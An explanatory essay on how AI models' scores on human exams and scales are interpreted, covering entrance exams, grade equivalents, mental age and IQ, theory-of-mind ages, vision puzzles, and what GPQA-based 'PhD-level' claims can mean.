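Marking also differs between people and models. The people who graded GPT-4's bar exam essays knew that a machine had written them. For most of the other essay exams, OpenAI hired one or two experienced graders, and it marked the remaining written answers itself using the official guidelines.

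### How 49 marks out of 229 reached the top fifth

A percentile on India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, can depend on several of these conditions at once. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tested GPT-4 on the 2023 paper. They removed the 37 questions that contained images, leaving 65 questions worth 229 of the 360 marks. GPT-4 scored 49 of those marks. They scaled this up to 77 out of 360 by assuming that the missing questions were equally difficult, and put GPT-4 at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile.

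The human candidates didn't do much better than 21 per cent. A score of about 97, or 27 per cent, was enough for the top tenth, and about 70 was enough for the top fifth. The questions are very hard, time is short, and wrong answers lose marks. On a question with four options and one right answer, a correct choice earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 1, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. The candidates are strong students, since they have to do well in another national exam before they can sit this one.

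The percentile depends heavily on the missing diagrams. If GPT-4 had left all the image questions blank, it would have scored 49 out of 360, well below the top fifth. To reach 70, it needed 21 of the remaining 131 marks, or 16 per cent, a somewhat smaller share than it earned on the text questions. The estimate is therefore plausible if GPT-4 could have read diagrams nearly as well as text, and otherwise too high.

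GPT-4 also had help with exam technique. A good candidate leaves a question blank when she is unsure. When Arora and colleagues explained the marking scheme to GPT-4 and let it skip questions, its total on all the multiple-choice questions fell from 308 marks to 198, out of 1,074. So they decided for it, collecting eight answers to each question and choosing the most common one. Where a question could have several right options, they kept only the options that appeared in at least three-quarters of the answers, a threshold tuned on earlier years' papers. On the multiple-choice questions of 2022 and 2023, a single answer earned 66 marks, voting earned 69, and voting with the threshold earned 72. The 80th to 90th percentile therefore describes GPT-4 using this whole procedure, without a time limit.

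The exam has one clear advantage over older tests, because the exam paper came out in June 2023 and GPT-4 could hardly have trained on it. But the score can't show how GPT-4 reached its answers, since JEE Advanced gives marks only for the final answer, to people as well as models. In a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4 got about 27 right, but its reasoning was sound in only 20 of those.

### Entrance exams in 2026

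Models now do much better on such exams. LifePrompt, a Japanese AI company, has tested models on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam every year since 2024. GPT-4 failed to qualify for any course in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 passed in 2025. In 2026 GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than the best successful applicant, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores* (2026).

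In China, a newspaper's education institute gave eight models the 2026 gaokao (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*, 2026). In Korea, a reporter tried three AI services on the English reading and maths questions of the new national entrance exam in November 2026 (Jung, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026).

| Exam | Best reported result | People in the comparison | Who marked it |
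|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, sciences | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 504 of 550 | Best successful applicant for the medical track, 454 | Cram-school teachers |
| Kyoto University, medicine | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 1,176 | Best successful applicant, 1,098 | Cram-school teachers |
| Gaokao, physics track | Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2, 708 of 750 | Candidates in Guangdong province | Two senior teachers, marking blind |
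| Korean exam, English and maths | Claude Opus 5.5, 74 of 74 questions | None | A reporter, using the official answer key |

The Tokyo test had fairly strict conditions. LifePrompt entered the exam papers as images and blocked web searches, according to *2년 전엔 탈락했는데…챗GPT, 도쿄대 입시 ‘수석 합격’ 점수 받아* (황, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. Teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of cram schools, marked the written answers by the standards they apply to real candidates.

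The model that scored 50 points above the best applicant beat everyone who got in, though they faced exam pressure that it didn't. The only percentile it can be given is the 100th. Claude Opus 4.5, another of the models, finished more than 100 points above the lowest passing score in every track, but below the top score. Without the scores in between, we can't tell whether it ranks in the middle of the successful applicants or near the top.

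The gaokao comparison is better in that it uses a whole province's candidates and the marking was blind. A score of 708 would put a candidate among the top scorers, whose results Guangdong withholds to keep schools from advertising them. Each model had one attempt at each question, with the same prompt. But the newspaper had to piece the questions together from versions circulating online, and it replaced the Guangdong geography paper with one from another province.

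Human marking rules also affected the result. Spark X2 lost two of 17 marks on the last maths problem for using a symbol from university mathematics. Taking marks off a school pupil for this helps check whether they can solve the problem with what the syllabus covers. A model has no syllabus, so the same deduction measures only whether it followed the conventions. 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports another test, in which Tencent's assistant Yuanbao got full marks in gaokao maths. The article comes from a trade outlet and reads partly like promotion, so it deserves less weight.

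The Korean exam shows how much results depend on the product. The paid version of Claude answered all 46 maths questions correctly, but the free version of ChatGPT got only 32. The exam was new, so prior exposure is unlikely to explain the gap. Jung cautions that settings, timing and access to tools differed, and that the test wasn't a controlled ranking.

After the Tokyo results, Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, said that people and AI shouldn't compete on the same field because AI excels at absorbing existing data. That is a good reason not to treat the model as a very gifted 18-year-old. The scores still mean something, though, because the model wrote correct proofs without looking anything up.

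### Whether hard questions are hard for both

A person who can solve difficult equations can almost always solve easy ones, so employers and teachers don't check. If the same questions were hard for models as for people, users could also trust a high-scoring model with easy questions.

Some results suggest that exams measure at least roughly the same thing in people and models. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, but 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. On the three sommelier exams, its score fell from 92 to 86 to 77 per cent as the level rose. In the private story test, people and GPT-4 were both weakest on minor details that they had to infer.

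A bigger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in Nature in 2024, compared successive models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM) on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. Each task ranged from very easy to very hard, and the human results came from the 189 adults whose answers Romero and colleagues later reused. The researchers classed each model answer as right, wrong or avoided.

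Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too, but the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, and people could not reliably spot them at any level. The newer and larger models got more questions right overall. They also gave plausible wrong answers much more often to questions that the older models would not have answered.

Because of the correlation, a model's score on a well-made exam gives some indication of how it will do on harder or easier questions. But models also make errors on easy questions, so success on hard ones doesn't reliably imply success on easy ones, as it usually does for people. GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the easy LeetCode problems, which somebody who could solve any of the hard ones would rarely do.

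Newer models still show some of this mismatch. In the Codeforces tests described earlier, o3's programs solved a problem rated 2900 far more often than one rated 1700. Those two problems are an extreme pair. Across the 18 ADeLe scales, success generally falls as the rated demand rises, though this trend can be badly wrong for a particular question.

The subjects that models find difficult have changed. Ma and colleagues expected models to do well where memory helps and badly where reasoning counts. On the University of Tokyo's 2025 entrance exam, o1 got 38 of 120 marks in science-track maths, according to VietNamNet's *ChatGPT vượt điểm thí sinh thật trong kỳ thi đầu vào* (2026). A year later GPT-5.2 Thinking got all 120, but only about 25 per cent on essay questions in subjects such as world history, where cramming should help most. LifePrompt and the teachers who marked the answers thought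 the models were poor at choosing relevant facts, structuring an answer and understanding what the question required.

Models are also still weak at reading pictures. On Japan's national Common Test in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 out of 100 over 15 subjects, compared with an estimated 58.1 for human candidates, according to Libertatea's Romanian report *ChatGPT a obținut un scor aproape perfect*. It read geometric figures correctly but made mistakes on maps of the world, though most school pupils would find the maps easier.

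Models seem to have become less sensitive to wording. Zhou and colleagues found that larger and more heavily trained models answered rephrased questions more consistently, although some instability remained at every level of difficulty.

A model with a perfect exam score may still miss some easy questions, because an exam is a small sample. If Claude Opus 5.5 got 4 per cent of such questions wrong in the long run, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of answering all 74 correctly. The result rules out error rates much above 4 per cent, but leaves open whether the model would miss one easy question in 50, a doubt nobody would have about a student with the same score.

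## School grades, mental ages and IQ scores

Percentiles and ranks compare an AI system with people of roughly one kind, while school grades and ages match it to a stage of childhood. Grades and ages are popular because everybody can picture a toddler or a sixth-grader. Test designers have used both for about a century and have long warned that they mean less than they seem to.

### What a grade equivalent is

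A pupil's grade equivalent is the school grade whose typical pupil gets the same score on the same test. US publishers write it as a grade and a month, counting ten months to a school year. In *The Time Trap*, Betebenner and DePascale (2024) explain that the median score of sixth-graders at the start of the year converts to 6.0, and the median at the end of the year to 6.9.

Publishers can't test every grade in every month, so they measure a few points and fill in the rest. Suppose a publisher gives a third-grade mathematics test of 40 questions to pupils at the start of grades 3 and 4, and the medians are 20 and 26. A score of 23 lies halfway between, so it becomes 3.5. To convert higher scores, the publisher has to guess how older pupils would do. If it assumes that the median keeps rising by six questions a year, a score of 32 becomes 5.0. If it assumes that the gains shrink to four questions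 in the next year and two in the year after, 32 becomes 6.0, and getting 31 questions right instead of 30 raises a pupil's result by half a school year.

Modern publishers link the tests of neighbouring grades to a common scale, so the guess is better informed. But Betebenner and DePascale point out that equally valid ways of building this scale give different answers.

A third-grader who scores 6.0 on the third-grade mathematics test has done as well on it as the publisher estimates a typical sixth-grader would. The publisher may never have given the test to sixth-graders. The score doesn't show that she can divide one fraction by another or work with ratios, because the test didn't cover those skills. Central Rivers AEA (2017), an education agency in Iowa, gives parents the example of a fourth-grader with a 6.3 and explains that the fourth-grade test contains no sixth-grade content. The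 score means only that the child did much better than average that day.

Such warnings are standard in the profession. The publisher of the Star tests, which many US schools use, caps the reported score at three grades above the pupil's own to prevent this misreading, according to Star Help. In its testing glossary, the University of Minnesota advises against adding, subtracting or averaging grade equivalents across tests, because the steps between them aren't equal. The psychologist Anita Woolfolk wrote in 1990 that most educators and psychologists thought nobody should use these scores at all (quoted by SUNY Cortland).

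The idea came back during the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers reported lost schooling in months or years of learning. Betebenner and DePascale tested that unit on results from four US states. In one state, with about 65,000 pupils per grade, about a third of third-graders gained as much in a single year as pupils gained over the two years from third grade to fifth. Around a quarter of the highest-scoring third-graders made no progress or went backwards. Betebenner and DePascale find these results unbelievable and blame the unit.

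One reason for such results is that pupils in the same grade differ much more than the averages of neighbouring grades do. In one of their data sets, the average mathematics score rose by only 0.41 standard deviations between third and fourth grade. A third-grader one standard deviation above the mean would therefore be nearly two and a half "years" ahead, and about one in six third-graders score at least that high.

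### Mental age and the original IQ

Mental age applies the same idea to intelligence tests. It is the age at which the typical child gets the same test result. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his student Théodore Simon published their first test in 1905 (Crump, 2021, *Intelligence Testing*). In their 1908 revision, they sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who could do the tasks for eight-year-olds but not those for older children had a mental age of eight, regardless of her actual age.

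Mental ages were hard to set correctly. *The Significance of the Binet Mental Ages*, a 1914 paper, brought together several testers' results and concluded that eleven-year-olds reached a mental age of only about 10.6 and twelve-year-olds about 10.9. An ordinary twelve-year-old would have looked more than a year behind.

Another early objection, more relevant to chatbots, appears in *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence* (1911), which argued that the tests mainly measured how fluently a child used words and so gave a "warped and partial" picture of intelligence. A test with that flaw would overstate a language model's intelligence.

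In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by real age, because being two years ahead means more at four than at twelve. Lewis Terman at Stanford later multiplied the result by 100 to get the intelligence quotient:

IQ = 100 × mental age / real age.

A lead of two years gives a four-year-old an IQ of 150, an eight-year-old 125 and a twelve-year-old about 117.

### Thurstone's criticism

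In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age a failure. He first pointed out that testers used two definitions, which give different numbers, without always noticing. A child's mental age could be the age at which the average score equals hers, or the average age of everyone who got her score.

Suppose researchers test children with an average age of 10, and the correlation between age and score is 0.7. A child gets the average score of eight-year-olds, so her mental age is 8 by the usual definition. If scores and ages follow straight-line trends, the average age of everyone with her score is 10 + 0.7² × (8 − 10), or about 9, because the sample has more older children doing badly for their age than younger ones doing well. With the same correlation in a sample whose average age is 12, that average would be about 10.

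His main objection was that mental age is not well defined for adults. Average scores stop rising somewhere in the teens, so 40-year-olds score no higher on average than 16-year-olds. Their average score therefore corresponds to every mental age from 16 to 40. Anyone who scores above the adult average has no mental age, because no age group averages that high.

Thurstone proposed reporting a child's percentile or standard score among children of the same age. Testers could still compare an eight-year-old with ten-year-olds by looking up where her score would fall among theirs.

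The adult objection applies more strongly to machines than it did to people, because many systems now beat the average adult at a task, and no mental age describes such a performance. The dispute over definitions applies too, since a model's "age" under the less common definition depends on how many people of each age the researchers tested. Stern's quotient makes no sense for a machine, because the time since its release is not comparable to a person's age. Thurstone's remedy works only in part, since a model has no age group of its own, but his suggestion for comparing across ages works well. Researchers could report that a model is at the 80th percentile of six-year-olds and the 30th of ten-year-olds on a given test, provided that children of both ages had taken it.

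Psychologists eventually did much of what Thurstone wanted. David Wechsler's test for adults in 1939 abandoned mental age, and the modern "deviation IQ" is

IQ = 100 + 15*z*,

where *z* is the person's standard score among people of the same age. An IQ of 130 means two standard deviations above the mean, or about the 98th percentile. It is no longer a quotient, although the name has stuck.

### The ladder from toddler to PhD

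The best-known school labels for AI come from people who worked at OpenAI. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, gave hers in an interview at Dartmouth in June 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher there, published his the same month in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave his at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model | Murati | Aschenbrenner | Altman |
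|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | Preschooler | – |
| GPT-3 | Toddler | Elementary-school pupil | High-school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| Later models | PhD-level at specific tasks, in about a year and a half | As smart as PhDs or experts, by about 2027 | GPT-5: a PhD-level expert in any topic |

All three were describing GPT-3, but their answers range from a child who can barely talk to a teenager. This disagreement is unsurprising, because nobody computed the labels. A grade equivalent requires a test that both the model and typical pupils have taken, and GPT-3 and toddlers have no such test in common. Their abilities also differ. GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph about the French Revolution, which a toddler can't do, but it couldn't do physical tasks that a toddler can, such as finding her shoes.

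Murati offered no evidence in the interview beyond the general trend. Altman was describing what it felt like to talk to each model, which is a reasonable thing for a user to report, though feelings about a conversation depend heavily on what one talks about. (What "PhD-level" could mean is a question of its own.)

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, while conceding that comparing AI with human intelligence is difficult and flawed. He showed typical outputs of each model and noted that GPT-4 did better than most high-school students on college admission and placement exams. He then estimated how much computing power, and the efficiency of its use, had grown between the two models. He expected similar growth by about 2027 and argued that it should bring another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

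The weak point is the phrase "as large as", which implies equal steps between school levels. Grade equivalents don't have equal steps even for children. The forecast doesn't really need the school comparison, because trends in computing power and test scores support it. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so the prediction of a big jump has held up better than the scale he used to express it.

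The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's comparison with 13-to-14-year-olds, discussed earlier, comes closer to a true grade placement, because pupils had answered the same questions and the claim covered only those questions.

### Question sets with school names

Some benchmarks have school grades in their names. GSM8K, short for "Grade School Math 8K", is a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI's researchers built around 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

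"Grade school" describes the mathematics needed to solve the problems, not how well pupils do on them. The children aged 9 to 12 whom OpenAI tested got only 60 per cent. A model that gets nearly everything right has therefore done better than such children, and "grade-school level" would understate its ability on these problems. The label would overstate the model's ability if readers took it to cover everything else pupils learn.

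Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who reviewed 445 AI benchmarks, doubt that GSM8K shows reasoning at all. One of them, Adam Mahdi, said that a first-grader who adds two and five correctly hasn't shown mastery of mathematical reasoning, as Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* reports. The comparison is a little unfair to GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. Stronger evidence comes from a new set of questions, on which models did significantly worse. This suggests that some had been trained on the old problems.

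School levels can also suggest an order of difficulty that doesn't hold for models. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, has separate sections for elementary, high-school and college subjects. GPT-3 got 47 per cent on college medicine and 35 per cent on college mathematics, but only about 30 per cent on elementary mathematics, where guessing would give 25. The elementary section involved more calculation, which GPT-3 was bad at. No single school grade describes these results, and averaging the sections to find one would hide that GPT-3 did better on some college subjects than on elementary mathematics.

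### Theory-of-mind ages

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, know or want. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories. In one kind of story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. The child is then asked what Sam thinks is in the bag. Very young children tend to answer "popcorn", because they know that is what's inside. Most children answer correctly by about age five.

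In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, wrote that a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70 per cent of theory-of-mind tasks, about as well as seven-year-olds. He reported that a version from November 2022 solved 93 per cent, about as well as nine-year-olds, and newspapers repeated the age comparisons.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks by changing the stories slightly. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the November model still predicted that she would expect chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read and when she had filled the bag herself, though a nine-year-old would have no trouble with any of these versions. Not understanding transparent plastic could explain the first mistake, but not the others.

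Shapira and colleagues then tested a larger set of models on six kinds of social-reasoning task and found that these also succeeded on some standard questions but failed on altered ones. Romero and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb.

Kosinski made the test stricter in response to the criticism. In the version he published in 2024, each task came in eight forms, including ones in which Sam's belief is true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The November 2022 model now solved 20 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

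Under stricter scoring, one model thus went from matching nine-year-olds' success rate to solving a fifth of the tasks. The comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds is also doubtful, because the children heard different stories and didn't have to pass eight versions of each. This probably put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It also means that "six" isn't a mental age in Binet's sense, which requires the children and the model to take the same test.

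A larger study in 2024, by James Strachan and colleagues, gave the same battery of tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as the people or better on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at spotting a faux pas, where a character says something hurtful without knowing it, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer. Thurstone's objection therefore already applied to GPT-4's performance on false beliefs, which can't be expressed as a mental age.

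These results are for models now several generations old. Newer ones would very likely pass the popcorn story, but Ullman's altered versions have been on the internet since 2023, so passing them is weaker evidence than it was then. To assign a current model a mental age, researchers would need to test both the model and children on the same new stories.

### Vision models and three-year-olds

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested children in *BabyVision*. They collected 388 picture puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle, finding the matching shadow and counting stacked blocks. In January 2026 the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, while sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 per cent.

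The children took a shorter version with 20 questions in one 45-minute class period. Twenty children took part at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school population. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below typical six-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, a gap of 20 percentage points is four questions, so the placement is rough. The paper's abstract claims that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", which is hard to reconcile with the results. Gemini got about half of the full set right and still beat the three-year-olds on the short version. Unless the short version was unusually easy for Gemini, a typical three-year-old must have missed about half of the questions or more.

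Models have since improved a great deal on the full set. The figures for newer models below come from companies that make them, Qwen (Alibaba's AI team) and Kimi (2026), the brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| System | Answering directly | Able to run code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9 |
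| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5 |
| Adults | 94.1 | – |

Code helps because a model can use it to crop, enlarge and measure the picture. It adds 20 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score, the same as the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds, so any age assigned to this model would depend on whether it had its tools. The puzzles have also been public since January, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar ones.

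*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) shows that a model's mistakes can be quite unlike a child's. Vision models cut a picture into small patches before processing it. The team drew rows of objects across ten patches and asked a Qwen model to count them. The model counted six or eight objects correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, but ten objects only 27 per cent of the time, and it never counted twelve or more correctly. Yet a simple statistical program could always read the correct number from the model's encoding of the picture, so the model had the information but couldn't use it. A young child's counting doesn't go from nearly perfect at eight objects to always wrong at twelve.

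The strongest models, including Claude Fable 5, score far below adults on a different set of simple picture puzzles, though Claude Fable 5 seemed close to adult level on the first set. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 questions of 17 kinds, such as counting faces or separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Three people is a small sample, but the lowest of their scores was 94.1 per cent, so a larger sample would hardly narrow the gap.

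### IQ scores for chatbots

Published IQ scores for chatbots come from several tests, which are rarely named in headlines. In 2023 Eka Roivainen, a Finnish psychologist, gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of the Wechsler adult test and calculated a verbal IQ of 155. But ChatGPT couldn't work out the answer when he asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

A score of 155 is 3.67 standard deviations above the mean, a level about one person in 8,000 reaches. The publisher set the norms for that edition with 2,450 Americans, in age groups of no more than about 200, so the top of the scale is based more on an assumed bell curve than on people who scored that high. Wechsler norms also depend on age, so the same answers can give a chatbot a different IQ if the tester scores it as a 70-year-old instead of a 25-year-old.

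The journalist Maxim Lott compares chatbots on the website Tracking AI. He uses an online practice test of 35 pattern puzzles from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on it. On a second set of puzzles that had never been on the internet, it scored 116. On the bell curve, about one person in 120 reaches 136, and one in seven reaches 116. Training on the public puzzles could explain the gap, and so could differences in how the two tests convert correct answers to IQ.

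The chatbots in this comparison usually got the puzzles as written descriptions, so part of the interpretation was already done for them. OpenAI's descriptions of exam graphs may have helped GPT-4 in the same way. Models that got the puzzles as pictures did much worse.

Other parts of an IQ test are also uninformative when given to a chatbot. Roivainen left out the task of repeating a string of digits as meaningless, because the digits stay in the chatbot's prompt, as the stories did in GPT-4's reading test. Researchers at Google included memory tasks when they gave Wechsler tests to several models in 2024, and most of the models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile. Vocabulary questions have a similar flaw. They work for people because someone who knows many words has usually been good at learning them from limited reading, but a language model's reading isn't limited in the same way.

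Altman said in early 2025 that AI seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ every year, though he added that this wasn't a scientific claim. Taken literally, that rate would soon give AI a score that probably no living person has. Only about one person in 80 billion would have an IQ of 200, so no norm group could include such a person and no test publisher could check the score.

The Google researchers' results also show why a single IQ describes these models poorly. Most scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension, but the models that could take the picture-based reasoning tests scored between the 0.1st and the 10th. A model at the 98th percentile on the verbal part (an IQ of about 131) and the 1st on the visual part (about 65) would average 98, which is an ordinary person's IQ, even though the model is far from ordinary on both parts.

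## What “PhD-level” and “expert-level” can mean

The PhD is the top rung of the school ladder that Sam Altman and others have applied to AI models. It is an awkward rung to measure. A publisher can test a few thousand sixth-graders and find a typical score, but PhD holders share no common exam, and a chemist and a historian with doctorates may have little knowledge in common. People who call a system "PhD-level" may mean any of these things:

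- It answers questions that somebody wrote for PhD holders.
- It scores as well as PhD holders do on the same questions.
- It can do what earning or holding a PhD requires, above all finding out something new.

A keen amateur can answer some questions from a doctoral chemistry exam. A recent graduate who has never done research might match the average score of chemists who left the laboratory years ago. Companies mostly publish test scores, while their critics mostly have research in mind, so they often disagree about what "PhD-level" means as much as about what AI systems can do.

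### How GPQA was made

Most PhD-level claims rest on GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers hired about 60 freelancers who had or were pursuing PhDs in these subjects. A freelancer wrote each question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried it and sent comments, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Then three people from other fields tried it with full access to the web.

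The question writers earned bonuses when fellow specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not. This encouraged them to write hard questions with clear answers.

The specialists answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly, or 74 per cent after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the specialists later recognized. The outsiders, who were PhD holders or doctoral students in other fields, answered 34 per cent correctly, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the newsletter From the New World. That is only slightly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, even after spending more than half an hour on a question.

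### Why the experts score 65, 70 or 81 per cent

Most developers now report results on a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, a company that tests models, describes these as questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of the outsiders did. Several figures for human experts are in circulation:

| Figure | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
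| 65% | Rein's specialists | The whole pool of 546 |
| 69.7% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI in 2024 | Diamond |
| 81.2% | Rein's specialists | Diamond |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, uses the 81.2 per cent as its baseline. The same people scored both the 65 per cent and the 81.2 per cent. The second score is higher mainly because their correct answers helped to decide which questions went into the subset.

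If two specialists each have a 65 per cent chance of correctly answering any question in a large pool, both will be right on about 42 per cent of the questions. If a researcher keeps only those questions, the two specialists will have a perfect score on them, but a third specialist of the same ability would still get about 65 per cent. The specialists' actual average was 81.2 per cent, not 100, because Rein and colleagues also kept questions that one specialist had missed, provided that this person then understood the mistake. With two specialist answers per question, that average implies about 74 such questions out of 198.

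The same selection lowered the outsiders' score from 34 per cent on the whole pool to about 22 per cent on Diamond, which is worse than guessing.

OpenAI's 69.7 per cent avoids this problem because its experts played no part in choosing the questions. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of AI models, also uses a figure of about 70 per cent. OpenAI's figure is the best of the three baselines for Diamond, though the company's announcement omits how many people took part, how long they had and what they could look up.

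Some sources also misattribute these figures. *GPQA*, a page in the UK government's public library of AI tests, credits the 69.7 per cent to the original paper, but it comes from experts OpenAI recruited the year after that paper appeared. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* attributes the 65 and 34 per cent to Diamond, but they come from the original paper.

These differences can change the date of a milestone. By OpenAI's baseline, its model o1 overtook the experts in September 2024. By Stanford HAI's account, o3 was the first to do so, at the end of that year. The AI Index also expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. The best score for 2025, 93 per cent, is about 115 per cent of the index's expert baseline, but would be 133 per cent of OpenAI's.

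### The claim for o1

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. These are the results for a single attempt at each question, with the score of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, for comparison:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% |
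| All | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% |

o1 plainly answers many questions written for PhD holders. Whether it scores as they do is less certain. Its overall lead over the 69.7 per cent comes from physics, and OpenAI published no expert scores by subject, so nobody can tell whether o1 beat the chemists. The set is also small. If OpenAI had one human answer per question, two equally able test-takers would differ by 7.6 points or more about one time in twelve. Against the 81.2 per cent baseline, o1 was below the experts.

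OpenAI wrote that the result doesn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". This is a narrower claim than saying o1 could do a PhD holder's job, and it fairly describes a result on a multiple-choice test. The word "some" matters because the recruited PhD holders got three questions in ten wrong.

From the New World objects to GPQA on other grounds, arguing that a test that clever outsiders fail must measure narrow expertise, so companies shouldn't advertise it as a test of reasoning. The outsiders' score of 34 per cent shows that specialist knowledge matters. But o1's main advance over GPT-4o was training in working through a problem step by step, and it scored 33 points higher in physics. Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain that gain, so the test probably measures both knowledge and reasoning.

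Later models have removed most of the doubt about scores. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent on Diamond, which is about 190 of the 198 questions and far above every human baseline. That score may even be suspiciously high. According to the unofficial index LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that around 8 per cent of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. If so, Astra's answers must have matched the key on at least half of the faulty questions. It could have inferred the intended answers, or they could have been in its training data, since the questions have been public since 2023.

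A model's score still depends on how it is run. In December 2025 the UK government's page listed 92.9 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 65.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, below the 69.7 per cent. Gemini took 70 minutes and GPT-5.1 took two, so GPT-5.1 probably did very little reasoning. GPT-5.1 was a newer version of the model that Altman had described as a PhD-level expert four months earlier.

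### GPT-5 and the expert in everything

The claims for GPT-5 in August 2025 were broader. Altman told reporters before the launch that it "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic", the BBC reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch event he called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence". A month earlier, Elon Musk had said that his company's Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions".

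GPT-5 could answer questions written for PhD holders, and models of its generation scored well above the recruited experts on GPQA. But that test covers only three sciences, so it can't support a claim of expertise in "any topic". On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of about 2,500 specialist questions from dozens of academic subjects, the best accuracy that Stanford HAI records for 2025 is 38.3 per cent. That score doesn't show how a model ranks among people, since no single expert could answer most of the questions either.

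The GPQA outsiders' results show that "an expert in any topic" is a poor description of a PhD holder. Testing Altman's claim would require a panel with one specialist per subject, each answering only the questions in that subject. A system that matched the whole panel could answer far more questions than any person with a doctorate, but it might still be unable to write a thesis.

### What the critics think a PhD is

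Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, tried to give "PhD-level" a workable meaning in Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). Because people can always look up facts, he proposed that it mean the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Many doctoral programmes test this ability with an oral exam, in which the candidate answers questions about a list of papers.

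Fortnow gave GPT-5 such an exam on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the shortest route through a network. One proves that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't. The answers were more technical than he would have liked, but he thought GPT-5 would probably have passed. But he objected that a PhD also requires significant original research, and he had never got a language model to make real progress on an open question.

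The trial was informal, with two papers and one examiner who knew he was questioning a machine. A reader replied that an oral exam works for people because they can't remember much without understanding it. A model may be able to discuss a paper fluently without the understanding that such fluency would indicate in a student, which is the problem of measurement invariance again. Another reader thought GPT-5 was as insightful as a good PhD student over half an hour, but couldn't keep working on one problem for months.

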